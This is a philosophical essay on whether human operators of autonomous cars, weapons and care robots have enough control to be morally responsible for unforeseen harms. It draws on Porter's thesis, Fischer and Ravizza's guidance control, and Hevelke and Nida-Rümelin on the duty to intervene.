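# Do Human Operators of Autonomous Systems Have Enough Control to Be Morally Responsible?

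## The control condition and the operator's position

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, such as cars that drive whole journeys, weapons that find their own targets, and robots that lift residents in care homes. Most still have a human operator, who switches the system on, sits in it or watches it on a screen, and who may have to take over when it can't handle a situation. Philosophers disagree about whether the operator is morally responsible when the system causes harm. Much of the disagreement is about control, because on most accounts of moral responsibility, people are responsible only for what they controlled.

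Zoë Porter's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), describes a woman called Jacinta whose self-driving car is in fully autonomous mode. To avoid a traffic jam, the car takes a street beside a park, where trees cast striped shadows on the road. A small child runs out from behind some parked cars, but because of the broken sunlight, the front sensors take a few seconds to detect the child. The car then issues a transition demand (also called a takeover request), which is a request that the human take control. Jacinta has too little time to take over, and although the car has begun to slow down by itself, it hits the child. Porter asks the reader to assume that nobody was careless, since neither Jacinta nor the engineers foresaw the harm and their failure to foresee it was reasonable.

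Jacinta chose to let the car drive. When the danger came, she could reach the wheel but had too little time to use it. The question is whether she had enough control to be morally responsible for the child's injury.

### What it takes to be responsible

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish three senses of "responsible". If a fly gets in a scientist's eye and she stumbles, breaking a tube of poison that kills her colleagues, she is causally responsible for their deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means that others would be right to respond to her with disapproval or punishment. Role responsibility covers the duties of a position, such as her duty to check the glass for cracks. Jacinta is certainly part of the cause, since without her the car would not have been on that street, and she may have had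 a duty to stay ready to drive. But that is not enough to make her morally responsible for the injury.

Porter, drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, divides moral responsibility into two stages. A harm is attributable to a person when her connection to it makes it fair for others to ask her to justify it. She is blameworthy if she then has no good justification. An operator can therefore have to answer for a harm without deserving blame for it. Jacinta might explain that she used the car as its makers intended and was ready to drive, and her questioners might accept that. But if she had no relevant control at all, the usual view is that it would be unfair even to ask her for a justification, and that she is more like a bystander than a driver with a good excuse. Porter points out that control also matters at the second stage, because one can ask whether a person lost control through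 recklessness.

Porter lists four conditions for moral responsibility. The first two are that the person can reason and respond to moral considerations, and that she contributed to the outcome in some way. Anyone who fails one of these is exempt, meaning she is not a candidate for responsibility. The other two are control and knowledge. Under the control condition, a person is morally responsible for something only if she had enough control over it. Under the knowledge condition, she is responsible only if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might follow. Failing either of these excuses someone who would otherwise be a candidate. An ordinary adult operator meets the first two conditions almost automatically, so the argument about operators concerns control and knowledge.

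Both go back to Aristotle. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that people praise and blame voluntary acts but pardon, and sometimes pity, involuntary ones. Force and ignorance make an act involuntary. A forced act has its origin outside the agent, who contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries somebody off. When the origin lies in the person himself, Aristotle writes, the act is "in his power to do or not to do". This combines two ideas, being the source of an act and being able to refrain from it. Later philosophers have separated them, and the difference matters a good deal for people who work with machines.

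*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four things a person might have to be aware of to be blameworthy: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to her. In the entry's example, a man presses a wall button that he believes is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he is to blame for it, perhaps because he threw away the instructions unread. Philosophers also dispute how specific his foresight would have to be. Some think he must have believed that she might break her arm, others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt, and many would require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This dispute matters for Jacinta, who surely knew that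 cars sometimes hit people but did not know what striped shadows would do to the sensors. If the knowledge condition requires foresight that specific, few operators will meet it.

Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate conditions for moral responsibility, though some hold that knowledge is part of control, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The minority view has some appeal in the case of operators, because someone who cannot tell what a machine is about to do is badly placed to control it, however much time she has.

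### Kinds of control

Porter draws two distinctions within control, the first between direct and indirect control. A person controls something directly, as when she raises her arm, unless she does so only by controlling something else. She controls it indirectly when she acts through an intervening mechanism, such as software that turns her speech into text. By definition, nobody directly controls an autonomous car's driving while it drives itself. If Jacinta had taken the wheel, the car would have stopped being autonomous at that moment.

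Porter does not think that losing direct control threatens responsibility, and she seems right. We regularly hold people responsible for what they do through devices and institutions. Under a strict reading of the definition, even ordinary driving is indirect control, since a driver moves the car by moving her hands, and nobody excuses drivers for that reason. Responsibility becomes harder to justify when the operator lacks indirect control as well.

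The second distinction comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 theory Porter adapts to machines. Regulative control is the ability to make things go otherwise, which for an operator means the ability to intervene. An agent has guidance control when what actually happens comes from her own reasoning and responds to her reasons. In ordinary life the two go together. A driver who turns left because the road ahead is closed acts on her own reasons, and she could also have turned round and gone home.

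Harry Frankfurt published cases in 1969 that separate regulative control from guidance control. In Porter's version, an agent decides to do something, usually to shoot someone. Unknown to him, an outsider has planted a device in his brain that will force him to shoot if he wavers. He does not waver, so the device stays idle and he shoots as he had decided. He could not have done otherwise, so he lacked regulative control, yet most people judge him responsible because the shooting came from his own deliberation. If they are right, a person can be responsible without having been able to change the outcome, and guidance control explains why.

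David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane object to these cases with a dilemma about how the device works. The device has to react to some earlier sign that the man is going to waver. If the sign settles what he will decide, the case assumes that prior events determine his choice, and a philosopher who thinks such determination rules out responsibility has no reason to call him responsible. If the sign leaves the matter open, he could still have decided the other way, at least for an instant, so he had an alternative after all. Frankfurt's defenders have answered with more elaborate cases, and the dispute continues. Porter accepts Frankfurt's original conclusion. She holds that regulative control is enough to satisfy the control condition for responsibility but is not always necessary.

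Jacinta's inability to stop the car therefore does not excuse her if its behaviour was in some sense an expression of her own reasons, which depends on how far the car responds to those reasons. However, Frankfurt's gunman acts, whereas operators are usually blamed for failing to act. Suppose Jacinta had seen the child and, out of indifference, left the wheel alone, unaware that she had no time to use it. She would deserve condemnation for her attitude, but it is much less clear that she would be responsible for the injury, which she could not have prevented at that moment. So the ability to intervene may matter more for people who fail to act than for people who act.

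### Who the operator is and what she has to do

Responsibility for a machine's behaviour could fall on people in very different positions, whom Johanna Thoma divides into two groups in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). Low-level agents are people who would have faced the choice themselves without the machine, such as owners of self-driving cars and, on a larger scale, local authorities that use automated health decision systems. High-level agents are designers, distributors and regulators, who can shape the behaviour of many machines at once. Thoma's own concern is how machines should handle risk. She argues that an individual who faces one dangerous choice may reasonably prefer to be cautious, while a regulator who considers many such choices together has reason to pick whatever works out best in total.

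Porter, working from an earlier version, uses the distinction differently. High-level agents make it possible to use a system, and low-level agents put it to use. The operator is the low-level agent who uses, deploys or supervises a particular system in the field.

Thoma cautions that designers might build a machine to follow their best guess at its users' values without giving the users any say over the programming. The machine would then act on the users' behalf, but the users might be less responsible for what it did, and most of the responsibility might still lie with the designers. Jacinta seems to be such a user. The car drives for her, and nothing in the story suggests that she helped decide how it should behave on a shaded street.

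Operators also differ from one another. Jacinta is a private user who decides when and where to switch the system on, benefits from it, and probably has no special training. The safety driver of a test vehicle is an employee whose job is to watch the system and step in. She has a stronger duty to pay attention than Jacinta does, but less choice, since her employer may pick the vehicle, route and shift length. Porter assumes that operators' decisions are voluntary, but concedes that this may be optimistic because people inside powerful companies can have little power to refuse. The assumption fits the safety driver worst. She may never have decided to use the system, which is a problem if an operator's responsibility rests on that decision.

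A remote supervisor is further away still and sees only what the system and its data link supply. In another of Porter's cases, a missile locates a terrorist cell's munitions factory in the mountains and immediately destroys it while a command centre in a nearby region monitors the strike. Debris contaminates the only clean water of a village below, endangering a hundred lives. The command centre's staff were fully supervising the strike, but the missile left no interval between finding the target and destroying it, so it is hard to see what they could have stopped.

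Watching and intervening are different jobs, and Porter measures a machine's autonomy separately on each. For example, a car can drive an entire route under constant supervision, while a simpler device can do one small part of a task with nobody watching. In practice, a person who has not been paying attention cannot intervene effectively. How much of each job falls to the human depends on the type of automation. The common scale for road vehicles, from the engineering body SAE, runs from Level 0, where the human does the driving, to Level 5, where the system replaces the driver at all times.

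Most of the difficulty arises at two levels in the middle of the scale. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the human has to monitor the road constantly and correct mistakes without waiting for a signal. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and the human may attend to other things as long as she takes over when asked. The system can give her plenty of warning when the car is reaching the end of the motorway, but may give very little when something unexpected happens. An operator typically fails at Level 2 by not noticing a danger, and at Level 3 by not taking over in time. Whether a late response at Level 3 is a failure on her part depends on how much time the system gave her.

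Porter's case does not clearly fit one level of this scale. She describes the car as being in fully autonomous mode, and she says that users of both Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles have a duty to stay alert for transition demands. But on this scale, a Level 4 car should bring itself to safety without human help. Jacinta would be a passenger in such a car, and leaving the wheel alone would not be a failure on her part. A car that needs her to respond within seconds is a Level 3 car, and the question about her control is hardest if we read the case that way.

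### The responsibility gap

If neither operators nor designers meet the control condition, there may be harms for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004, arguing that for a growing class of actions by learning machines, nobody "has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. On Porter's reading, he rules out the programmer and the commander because neither the programming nor the order settles what the weapon will do, and he rules out the machine because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish such a gap from the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible but nobody can work out their shares. Their example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987 with the loss of nearly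 200 lives after a series of separate failings by different people. They deny that autonomous systems must produce a gap. Porter concedes more than they do, accepting that operators and designers sometimes lack the control and knowledge that responsibility normally requires, but she rejects the inference that nobody is then responsible. She points out that Sparrow himself describes the commander who sends the weapon into action as accepting the risk that it will go wrong, which is difficult to square with the claim that the commander is not responsible for the result.

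## Whether the system answers to the operator's reasons

Jacinta had no time to stop the car, so any control she had over what happened to the child was guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza developed that idea for people acting with their own hands, although one of Fischer's standard examples involves a vehicle. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) imagines turning his car to the right in the normal way, unaware that faulty steering would have sent it right whatever he did. Like Frankfurt's gunman, he has guidance control without being able to do otherwise. If a seizure had jerked the wheel to the right, he would have caused the turn without guiding it.

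Software steers Jacinta's car. Porter adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirements to find out whether the operator of such a machine can still have guidance control over what it does.

### Guidance control of actions and consequences

In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if it flows from her own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the action came about, such as through ordinary deliberation or a neurosurgeon's stimulation of the brain. To test a mechanism, we keep it the same, imagine the person had reasons to act differently, and ask what she would do.

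Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, distinguishes three grades of responsiveness to reasons. A strongly responsive person would recognise any sufficient reason to act differently, choose accordingly and act. Responsibility does not require this much, because weak-willed people who know better are still responsible for what they do. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the person has a reason to act differently and does so for that reason. Moderate responsiveness, which Fischer adopts, also requires her to recognise reasons in a minimally coherent pattern. A driver who speeds past a school, knowing that she should not, can therefore be moderately responsive, provided she understands a sensible range of reasons for slowing down, including moral ones, and at least one of them, such as the sight of a police car, would make her slow down.

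To be responsible, a person must also act from a mechanism that is her own. Someone could secretly control a person's brain in a way that responded well to reasons, and the person would still not be responsible. Fischer thinks that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which means holding certain beliefs about themselves. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), he describes these beliefs as a normal product of moral education. A child learns that her choices and movements make a difference to the world, and that she is a fair target for certain moral reactions because of them.

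Harms are usually consequences of actions, and the theory has a second stage for consequences. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) separate the mechanism that leads to the action from the process that leads from the action to an event in the outside world. Suppose a person does A through a mechanism of type M, and A causes a consequence C through a process of type P. The whole sequence is responsive if some other action, A*, meets two conditions. First, in some possible situation where M operates, she has a reason to do A* and does it. Second, if she did A* and a process of type P followed, C would not happen. For the second condition, Fischer and Ravizza ignore any event that did not actually occur but would have brought about C by another route. Frankfurt's gunman passes because the device in his brain never fired, so they leave it out, and without his shot the victim would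 have lived.

Their example of someone who fails is Joan, who sees a missile heading for Washington, D.C. She cannot keep it away from the city, but she deflects it towards a less populated district. She is responsible for where in the city it lands, but not for the fact that it hits Washington, which would have happened whatever she did.

### Porter's extension to machines

Porter puts the machine's output where Fischer and Ravizza have the person's action. An operator has guidance control over an output if she meets three requirements:

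- **Ownership:** the output issues from her own practical reasoning.
- **Receptivity:** the output responds to considerations that she would recognise as reasons, including moral ones.
- **Reactivity:** the system carries that response through into what it actually does.

A person also has guidance control over the resulting harm only if it was reasonable to expect the harm to follow from the output and the harm occurred primarily because of the output. The last requirement is meant to exclude people like Joan, who make things worse in one respect while trying to limit a danger that somebody else created.

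In Porter's view, operators meet the ownership requirement because their reasoning explains why the system is running at all. They decide to use it, and everything it does afterwards results from that decision. Designers also meet the requirement, because their reasoning explains how the system runs.

Receptivity is harder to establish. Porter compares the facts that determine the system's output with the facts that would have figured in the operator's decision. If the car takes a detour that Jacinta would also have taken, there is some receptivity. But this match depends on how much the designers involved people like her, or at least how well they represented them. Adjustable ethical settings would let her directly choose some of the factors that affect the car's behaviour, but not control everything it does. An operator who relies on the designers for receptivity can have no more of it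 than they do, and their control over a learning system may be limited. They do not specify all its behaviour in advance, and the rules it learns from its training data may depend on features that no human would treat as a reason.

Machines are better than people at reactivity, which is a disadvantage when their receptivity is poor. People often see a good reason and fail to act on it, whereas a machine always takes the next step unless something outside interferes. In one of Porter's examples, a medical system increases a patient's medication based on several test results, one of which is wrong because of a sampling error. An experienced clinician would probably have ignored the odd result.

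### Foreseen and unforeseen harms

How much control the operator loses depends on how the harm came about. Porter distinguishes four cases, according to whether anyone involved foresaw what the system would do and whether anyone foresaw the harm. Every case begins with a voluntary human decision to develop or deploy the system.

| Row | The system's output | The harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
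| I | Foreseen | Foreseen | A weapon destroys its intended target |
| II | Foreseen | Unforeseen | A missile destroys a munitions factory, and the debris contaminates a village's water |
| III | Unforeseen | Foreseen | A system causes an expected kind of harm in a surprising way |
| IV | Unforeseen | Unforeseen | A lifting robot injures a care-home resident after reacting to a noise outside |

Row I also includes harms that fall within a system's known error rate. Cases that fit Row III are hard to imagine. Porter's closest real case is harmless. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go with moves human players had never seen, so its makers got the result they wanted in a way they had not expected.

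Porter focuses on Rows II and IV, and only on harms that people failed to foresee through no negligence of their own. If the makers of Jacinta's car had overlooked the effect of dappled sunlight because they were rushing to meet a deadline, Porter would treat this as negligence and move the case to Row I, even though the makers had not foreseen the harm. She also gives people the benefit of the doubt where it is unclear whether they should have known better. Her conclusions about control therefore apply to careful operators, and a careless operator could not use them as an excuse.

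Rows II and IV contain four kinds of case. One is emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions among a system's parts and its surroundings and which nobody can reduce to the behaviour of the parts. In one example, Tom, a resident, tells the lifting robot his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. No carer would treat the lawnmower as a reason to lift him more roughly. Porter concludes that receptivity fails completely here, for both operators and designers.

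In a genuine accident, the system does what people expected, but something else in its surroundings makes the result harmful. Porter's main example is the missile strike. Nobody had considered where the village's water supply was, so the output did not respond to its location as a reason. She thinks receptivity is normally missing in these cases too, unless the system limits the damage in the way its operator would have wanted.

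On Porter's account, an operator has more control when a mistake is her own than when it is the designers'. Suppose that Jacinta sends the car down a road that she wrongly believes to be within the conditions it can handle. Or suppose that Morgan, a seventeen-year-old who uses a research robot for school essays, never notices that its age filter is off in the factory settings, and it supplies traumatic accounts of Nazi medical experiments. Porter thinks that in both cases the system responds to the operator's reasoning, though that reasoning is mistaken. When designers make the error, the output responds to their faulty reasoning instead. So if Jacinta's car hit the child because of an undetected flaw in the design or training of its sensors, she fails the receptivity requirement. She would have had more control had the mistake been her own, which is counterintuitive but reasonable enough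 if control means that a person's own thinking shaped what happened.

The step from output to harm is less informative. Porter considers only harms that people reasonably failed to foresee, so requiring that the harm was reasonable to expect automatically rules out guidance control at this stage. She attributes this requirement to Fischer and Ravizza, but in *The Inevitable* they treat the agent's knowledge as a separate condition and test control only by what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. By that test, whoever ordered the missile strike did control the contamination of the water, since the water would have stayed clean without the strike. Not knowing this would happen might excuse him. To this extent, Porter counts the same ignorance as both a lack of knowledge and a lack of control.

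She concludes that operators always meet the ownership requirement, that their receptivity weakens as systems depend less on explicit instructions, and that some harms fall outside their guidance control. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks that losing guidance control need not matter, because an operator with overall control does not need it.

### Whose mechanism it is

The weak point in the extension is ownership. Fischer and Ravizza require the same mechanism to be the agent's own and to respond to reasons, but Porter finds ownership in Jacinta's decision to use the car and looks for receptivity in the car's software. Jacinta's deliberation seems to meet both requirements. It was hers, and it was responsive, since she would presumably have driven herself if the car had reported a sensor fault. The software may respond to reasons tolerably well, but it is hard to see what makes it her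 own mechanism apart from her having started it.

Starting a process does not seem to be enough for ownership in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. A taxi passenger starts a journey that would not have happened without her, but this does not make the driver's judgement at each junction her mechanism. Porter herself says that tracing responsibility back to operators takes a deeper explanation than the fact that they started the machine, and she looks for that explanation in the idea that operators delegate a task to the machine.

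Perhaps Jacinta could make the software her own by taking responsibility for it, as people do with their own ways of acting. She might sincerely believe that whatever the car does is an effect of her choice, and that others may fairly blame her for it. But her control would then depend on her attitude. A more complacent owner, who believed that the manufacturer is responsible for everything, would escape responsibility simply by believing it. A similar problem arises without machines. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss Alfred Mele's example of Phil, who has become convinced that moral responsibility is a useful myth. If people own only the mechanisms they think they can fairly be blamed for, Phil's deliberation seems not to be his own, yet few of us would excuse him for that reason. Fischer has since said that he could, if necessary, do without this subjective element, but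 then nothing in the theory would make the software Jacinta's.

Porter and Fischer also assess receptivity differently. Porter asks whether a particular output responded to the operator's reasons, whereas Fischer judges a mechanism by how it would work across a range of possible situations. On Fischer's approach, a car that reliably brakes for children in ordinary light may count as responsive even though it failed once in striped shade. We treat human drivers in much the same way, although Fischer's standard can look too generous because the failure is what matters to the child. If low sun dazzles a careful driver and she hits someone, people excuse her because she could not see, without concluding that her reasoning had stopped responding to reasons.

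A better defence of the operator's guidance control treats the software as part of the process that leads from her action to the harm, rather than as her own mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza do not require that process to belong to anybody. The gunman owns the deliberation that led him to fire, but not the flight of the bullet, and the death was sensitive to what he did. Jacinta's action was to send the car to the supermarket. Had the supermarket been closed, she would have had a reason to choose another shop, and presumably would have done so. The car would then have driven there instead and would not have hit the child. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no theory of when two processes belong to the same type, but automated driving to one shop and automated driving to another seem close enough. On this reading, Jacinta had guidance control over the injury, however poorly the software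 matched her reasons.

Software that makes its own decisions may not break the connection between Jacinta's action and the harm. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person can be fully blameworthy for what another agent freely and intentionally does, simply by intentionally creating the conditions for it in a way that causes it. If another human being's free decision need not break the connection, it is hard to see why a computer's output should. However, Blomberg's argument concerns people who deliberately set up the other agent's action, and Jacinta deliberately set up the car's journey but not the collision.

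The drawback of this defence is that it makes control very easy to have. The care-home manager who put the robot in Tom's room would have guidance control over Tom's injury, even though the robot's behaviour was emergent. A postman who unknowingly delivered a bomb would also have guidance control over the explosion. Neither seems blameworthy, and the knowledge condition would have to explain why. I don't think this objection is decisive, because ignorance is the natural excuse in both cases.

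Receptivity would still matter, because an operator can hardly anticipate what a machine will do if it responds to considerations she would never recognise. It may also be a sound standard for designing whole systems. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use a similar requirement, the tracking condition, in this way. The defence also works only for people who chose to use the machine, and an employee assigned to it may not have had a choice.

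### Failing to take over

Jacinta also failed to take the wheel, and having guidance control over sending the car out does not give her guidance control over that failure. Fischer describes a case much like the version in which Jacinta leaves the wheel alone out of indifference. A man, John, sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help, unaware that the child would drown even if he jumped in. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

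Frankfurt argued that responsibility for an omission does not always require the ability to do the thing omitted. In his version of the story, John could have reached the child in time, but if he had begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have overwhelmed him. He never considers it, so the desire never arises. John still could not have saved the child, but here he does seem responsible for not doing so.

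Fischer explains the difference by extending guidance control to omissions. A person has guidance control over a failure to move only if the failure comes from their own responsive mechanism and the outcome is sensitive to it. In the original story, the child drowns even if John jumps in, so John lacks guidance control. In Frankfurt's version, jumping in would have saved the child, and the desire that would have stopped John from jumping played no part in what happened.

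Jacinta is like the first John, because by the time the car asked her to take over, no movement of her hands would have prevented the injury. An operator who had plenty of time but forgot she was supposed to be watching is more like Sam, in a case Fischer takes from Randolph Clarke. Sam promises to babysit and forgets. A scientist monitoring his thoughts would have stopped him if he had been about to remember, but never needs to intervene. Sam could not have kept his promise, but Clarke holds him responsible for not turning up, because he is responsible for forgetting and would have gone if he had remembered.

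## When the ability to intervene counts as control

A supervising operator's job is to watch the system and step in when it fails. After an accident, people ask why she did not brake, press the stop button or call off the strike, so her regulative control, or ability to intervene, matters most. If she is a safety driver whose employer chose the car and the route, she did not even send the car out, so her responsibility depends almost entirely on whether she could have stopped it.

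The case of Sam, the forgetful babysitter, suggests that the ability to intervene is not strictly necessary, but the case depends on a hidden scientist who is ready to interfere and never does. Without such an unusual setup, an operator who could not have stopped the machine had no control over whether it stopped.

Porter thinks people can intervene directly, as Jacinta would have done by taking the wheel, or through mechanisms in the system, such as a procedure that slows the car and puts it into a low-risk state. Because the operator is present, she should be able to notice some hazards that the designers did not expect, and Porter finds it plausible that she has a duty to act on them. An operator may therefore have regulative control over a machine that responds poorly to her reasons.

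### Being in charge without steering

According to Porter, Ezio Di Nucci and Sven Nyholm hold that if people have regulative control over a system, their responsibility does not depend on whether they also have guidance control. Di Nucci distinguishes between controlling something, which means consciously adjusting it from moment to moment, and being in control of it overall. A surgeon who lets a junior colleague close a wound is not guiding the needle, but she is still in charge because she is watching and can take over. In the same way, an operator would be in charge of a machine that she starts, watches and can stop, even if the machine does most of the work.

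Di Nucci points out in *The Control Paradox* (2020) that people often introduce new technologies to improve their control over a task, then fear that the machines will take control away from them. He had already argued in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014) that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear robots, although he accepted that somebody needs to work out the limits of delegating to them. *Are drones out of control?* applies the idea to weapons, arguing that people who delegate some tasks to drones will normally keep control of the drones and gain control over the mission as a whole.

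Di Nucci and Porter disagree partly about words. Di Nucci equates guidance control with direct control, so when he says that operators do not need it, he means that they need not steer. Porter agrees about steering, but worries about losing the indirect kind of guidance control. Her more substantial reply is that in some cases of unforeseen harm, people have neither kind of control at the critical moment, or at least not in a form they can use.

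Control over a mission is also different from control over each event in it. If Jacinta's car crashes less often than she would, using it gives her some control over whether she hurts anybody in a year of travelling. That does not mean she controlled the collision beside the park. She is responsible for the child's injury only if she controlled that collision or made an earlier choice that connects her to it in the right way.

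### A power she can use

Porter says that an operator's regulative control may be "strict but not meaningful". An operator has strict regulative control if she is literally capable of taking over the system, or turning it off, before it causes harm. Her control is meaningful only if she can also do this in practice. Jacinta can intervene in the strict sense, because she knows how to drive and the wheel is in front of her, but that ability doesn't help the child.

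Porter expects this gap to widen as systems become more autonomous. Operators will have less time or capacity to step in when a machine needs less intervention and supervision. A machine that depends less on explicit instructions will also be harder to interpret quickly, and an intervention based on a misunderstanding could do more harm than good.

A usable power to intervene seems to require five things. The operator has to notice that something is wrong and understand it well enough to choose a response. She needs a suitable action and enough time to carry it out, and the action has to affect the outcome.

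Suppose a carer is standing beside the robot that lifts Tom. If the robot starts to pull harder without any visible sign, she won't notice until he cries out. If she hears the motor straining but can't tell whether the robot is correcting itself, she won't know whether stopping it would help Tom or drop him. She may understand what is happening but be unable to act because the care home has locked the stop button to keep residents from pressing it. Even with her hand on a working button, she may be too slow if the robot wrenches his shoulder in a quarter of a second. Or she may press the button in time, but the arms finish their movement before letting go.

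She needs all five at once. If each were present in nine out of ten emergencies, independently of the others, all five would be present in only about six out of ten. In practice, they are not independent, since a late warning leaves less time both to understand the problem and to act. Improving one also does not make up for the absence of another, so a bigger stop button does not help a carer who cannot tell when to press it.

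A missing element excuses the operator only if she is not to blame for its absence. A carer who failed to notice the danger because she was looking at her phone is not excused, but a carer whose robot gave no sign of the danger may be.

### The duty to intervene

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether it would be morally acceptable for the law to require users of self-driving cars to pay attention and step in, and to hold them liable for accidents they fail to prevent. They assume that the cars will have fewer and less severe accidents than the average driver.

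They see good reasons for the duty. If the cars reduced accidents by 15 per cent, and attentive users could lower the death rate by another 15 per cent, users would seem morally obliged to watch for failures. The duty would also allow the technology to develop gradually. But users could not nap on the way home or send the car off to find a parking space, and people who cannot drive because of age or disability could not use the cars at all.

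Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's main argument is that this duty is legitimate only if users have a real chance to prevent accidents. When the state holds a user responsible under the duty, it declares that he allowed a person to be killed or injured through his inattention. They quote the criminal-law theorists Simester and von Hirsch, who hold that official condemnation has to be true because people have a moral right not to have the state falsely label them as wrongdoers. The declaration about the user is true only if one could have expected him to foresee the danger and prevent it. If he never had a real chance to do so, the state has defamed him. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that once people can no longer intervene effectively, a duty to do so would be "morally indefensible".

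They doubt that users of sophisticated cars would have this chance. Accidents are hard to foresee, especially without a human driver who might look tired, angry or distracted. A timely warning from the car would solve this problem, but they think it unrealistic to expect dangers to be so predictable once cars drive as safely as people do. Users who recognise a danger may still react too slowly. Others may override a car that was in no danger of crashing, and as cars improve, interventions might cause more accidents than they prevent.

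Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also question whether anyone could stay alert for long enough. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. The user of a safer car might be watching for something that happens once in two million kilometres, or once in more than 130 years of driving 15,000 kilometres a year. They call their view of what users can do "an educated guess" and leave the final answer to empirical research. Experimenters have since measured how long people take to resume control.

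Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply two tests that are in some tension. They say that the duty to intervene is legitimate as long as it leads to fewer accidents than leaving the cars to drive themselves. They also say that a driver should not be held responsible if the average driver would have had no real chance of preventing the accident, either in principle or in the particular case. Suppose that attentive users could prevent 15 crashes in every 100. The duty would save lives, which would be a good reason to impose it. But in the other 85 crashes, the user could have done nothing, and it would be wrong to blame her for the injuries. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin partly avoid this problem by limiting the duty to dangers that a driver could reasonably anticipate and meet in time. Even so, a court could not infer the user's fault from the duty and the crash. It would have to find out what she could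 have done on that occasion.

The reference to the average driver causes a further difficulty. A 75-year-old with slow reactions may be unable to prevent an accident that most drivers could. If the state declares that she could have prevented it, the declaration is false, which is what Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to. The state might have grounds to blame her instead for using a car that she should have known she was too slow to supervise.

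Their argument protects inattentive users less than it may seem to. A user who was asleep when she should have been watching neglected her duty, even if watching would not have helped. In that case, it would be false to say that her neglect allowed the child to be injured.

### Not trying and not preventing

Fischer and Ravizza's "Sharks" case shows why these are separate accusations. John could not be bothered to rescue a drowning child, but a school of sharks would have stopped him if he had swum out.

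An operator might see a transition demand, believe she has time to respond, and carry on reading her messages, when in fact nobody could have taken over before the car hit a cyclist. Like John, she is responsible for not trying. This may be a serious fault, since as far as she knew, she was letting somebody get hurt. But she is not responsible for the injury, which would have been the same if she had dropped her phone at once.

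It may seem unfair that she escapes responsibility for the injury when another operator, who ignored the same demand with plenty of time to spare, does not. The two made the same choice for the same reasons, and they may deserve equally harsh criticism for it. Philosophers disagree about whether results determined by luck can make a person more blameworthy for a choice. But even someone who thinks the two operators are equally blameworthy can accept that only one is responsible for an injury.

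An intervention can also come too late to prevent a collision but still reduce the harm. If the operator could have braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, for half a second before the collision, the car would have hit the cyclist at about 36 kilometres an hour instead of 50. She is then responsible for any additional injury that the higher speed caused, much as Joan is responsible for where in Washington the missile lands. If nothing she did could have made any difference, she is responsible only for not trying.

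Fischer and Ravizza originally explained "Sharks" with an asymmetry between acts and omissions. They thought people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided, but are responsible for not doing something only if they could have done it. Frankfurt used his own version of the story to reject this asymmetry, and Fischer later abandoned it when he extended guidance control to omissions.

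Philip Swenson also rejects the asymmetry, but he concludes that we should stop holding Frankfurt's gunman responsible. He argues that it is difficult to excuse John because of the sharks while condemning the gunman despite the device in his brain. Both the sharks and the device make it impossible for the man to change the outcome, and neither plays any part in what actually happens.

This dispute makes no difference for the operator who ignored a hopeless demand. Fischer would excuse her from responsibility for the injury because no movement of hers would have prevented it, and Swenson would excuse her because she was unable to prevent it. One could instead resolve the conflict by holding John responsible for the death despite the sharks, which would make the operator responsible for the injury too. But this seems far too broad, because it would also apply to someone at home who watches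 the car on live video, wrongly believes that a key on her laptop will stop it, and doesn't bother to press the key.

The dispute does matter for an operator who had enough time, ignored the demand out of indifference, and would have frozen in panic if she had begun to respond. On Fischer's account, she can be responsible for the injury because turning the wheel would have prevented it and the panic never occurred. She is not responsible if responsibility always requires the ability to do otherwise. Panic is a much more realistic obstacle than a device in the brain, although it would usually be impossible to show afterwards that someone who did not try to respond would have panicked.

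### Less blame or none

Many operators have only a poor chance of preventing a harm. Porter observes that nobody has complete control over an action, since every action depends on some things beyond the person's control, including her having been born. The control condition therefore cannot require more than partial control, and it is not obvious whether an operator with very little control deserves less blame or none.

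David Brink and Dana Nelkin connect responsibility with having a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. On their account, whether a person has that opportunity depends partly on her capacities to recognise reasons and act on them, and partly on whether her situation lets her use those capacities. Operators are usually competent adults, so any unfairness is likely to lie in the situation. Opportunities can be more or less fair, so responsibility may also come in degrees.

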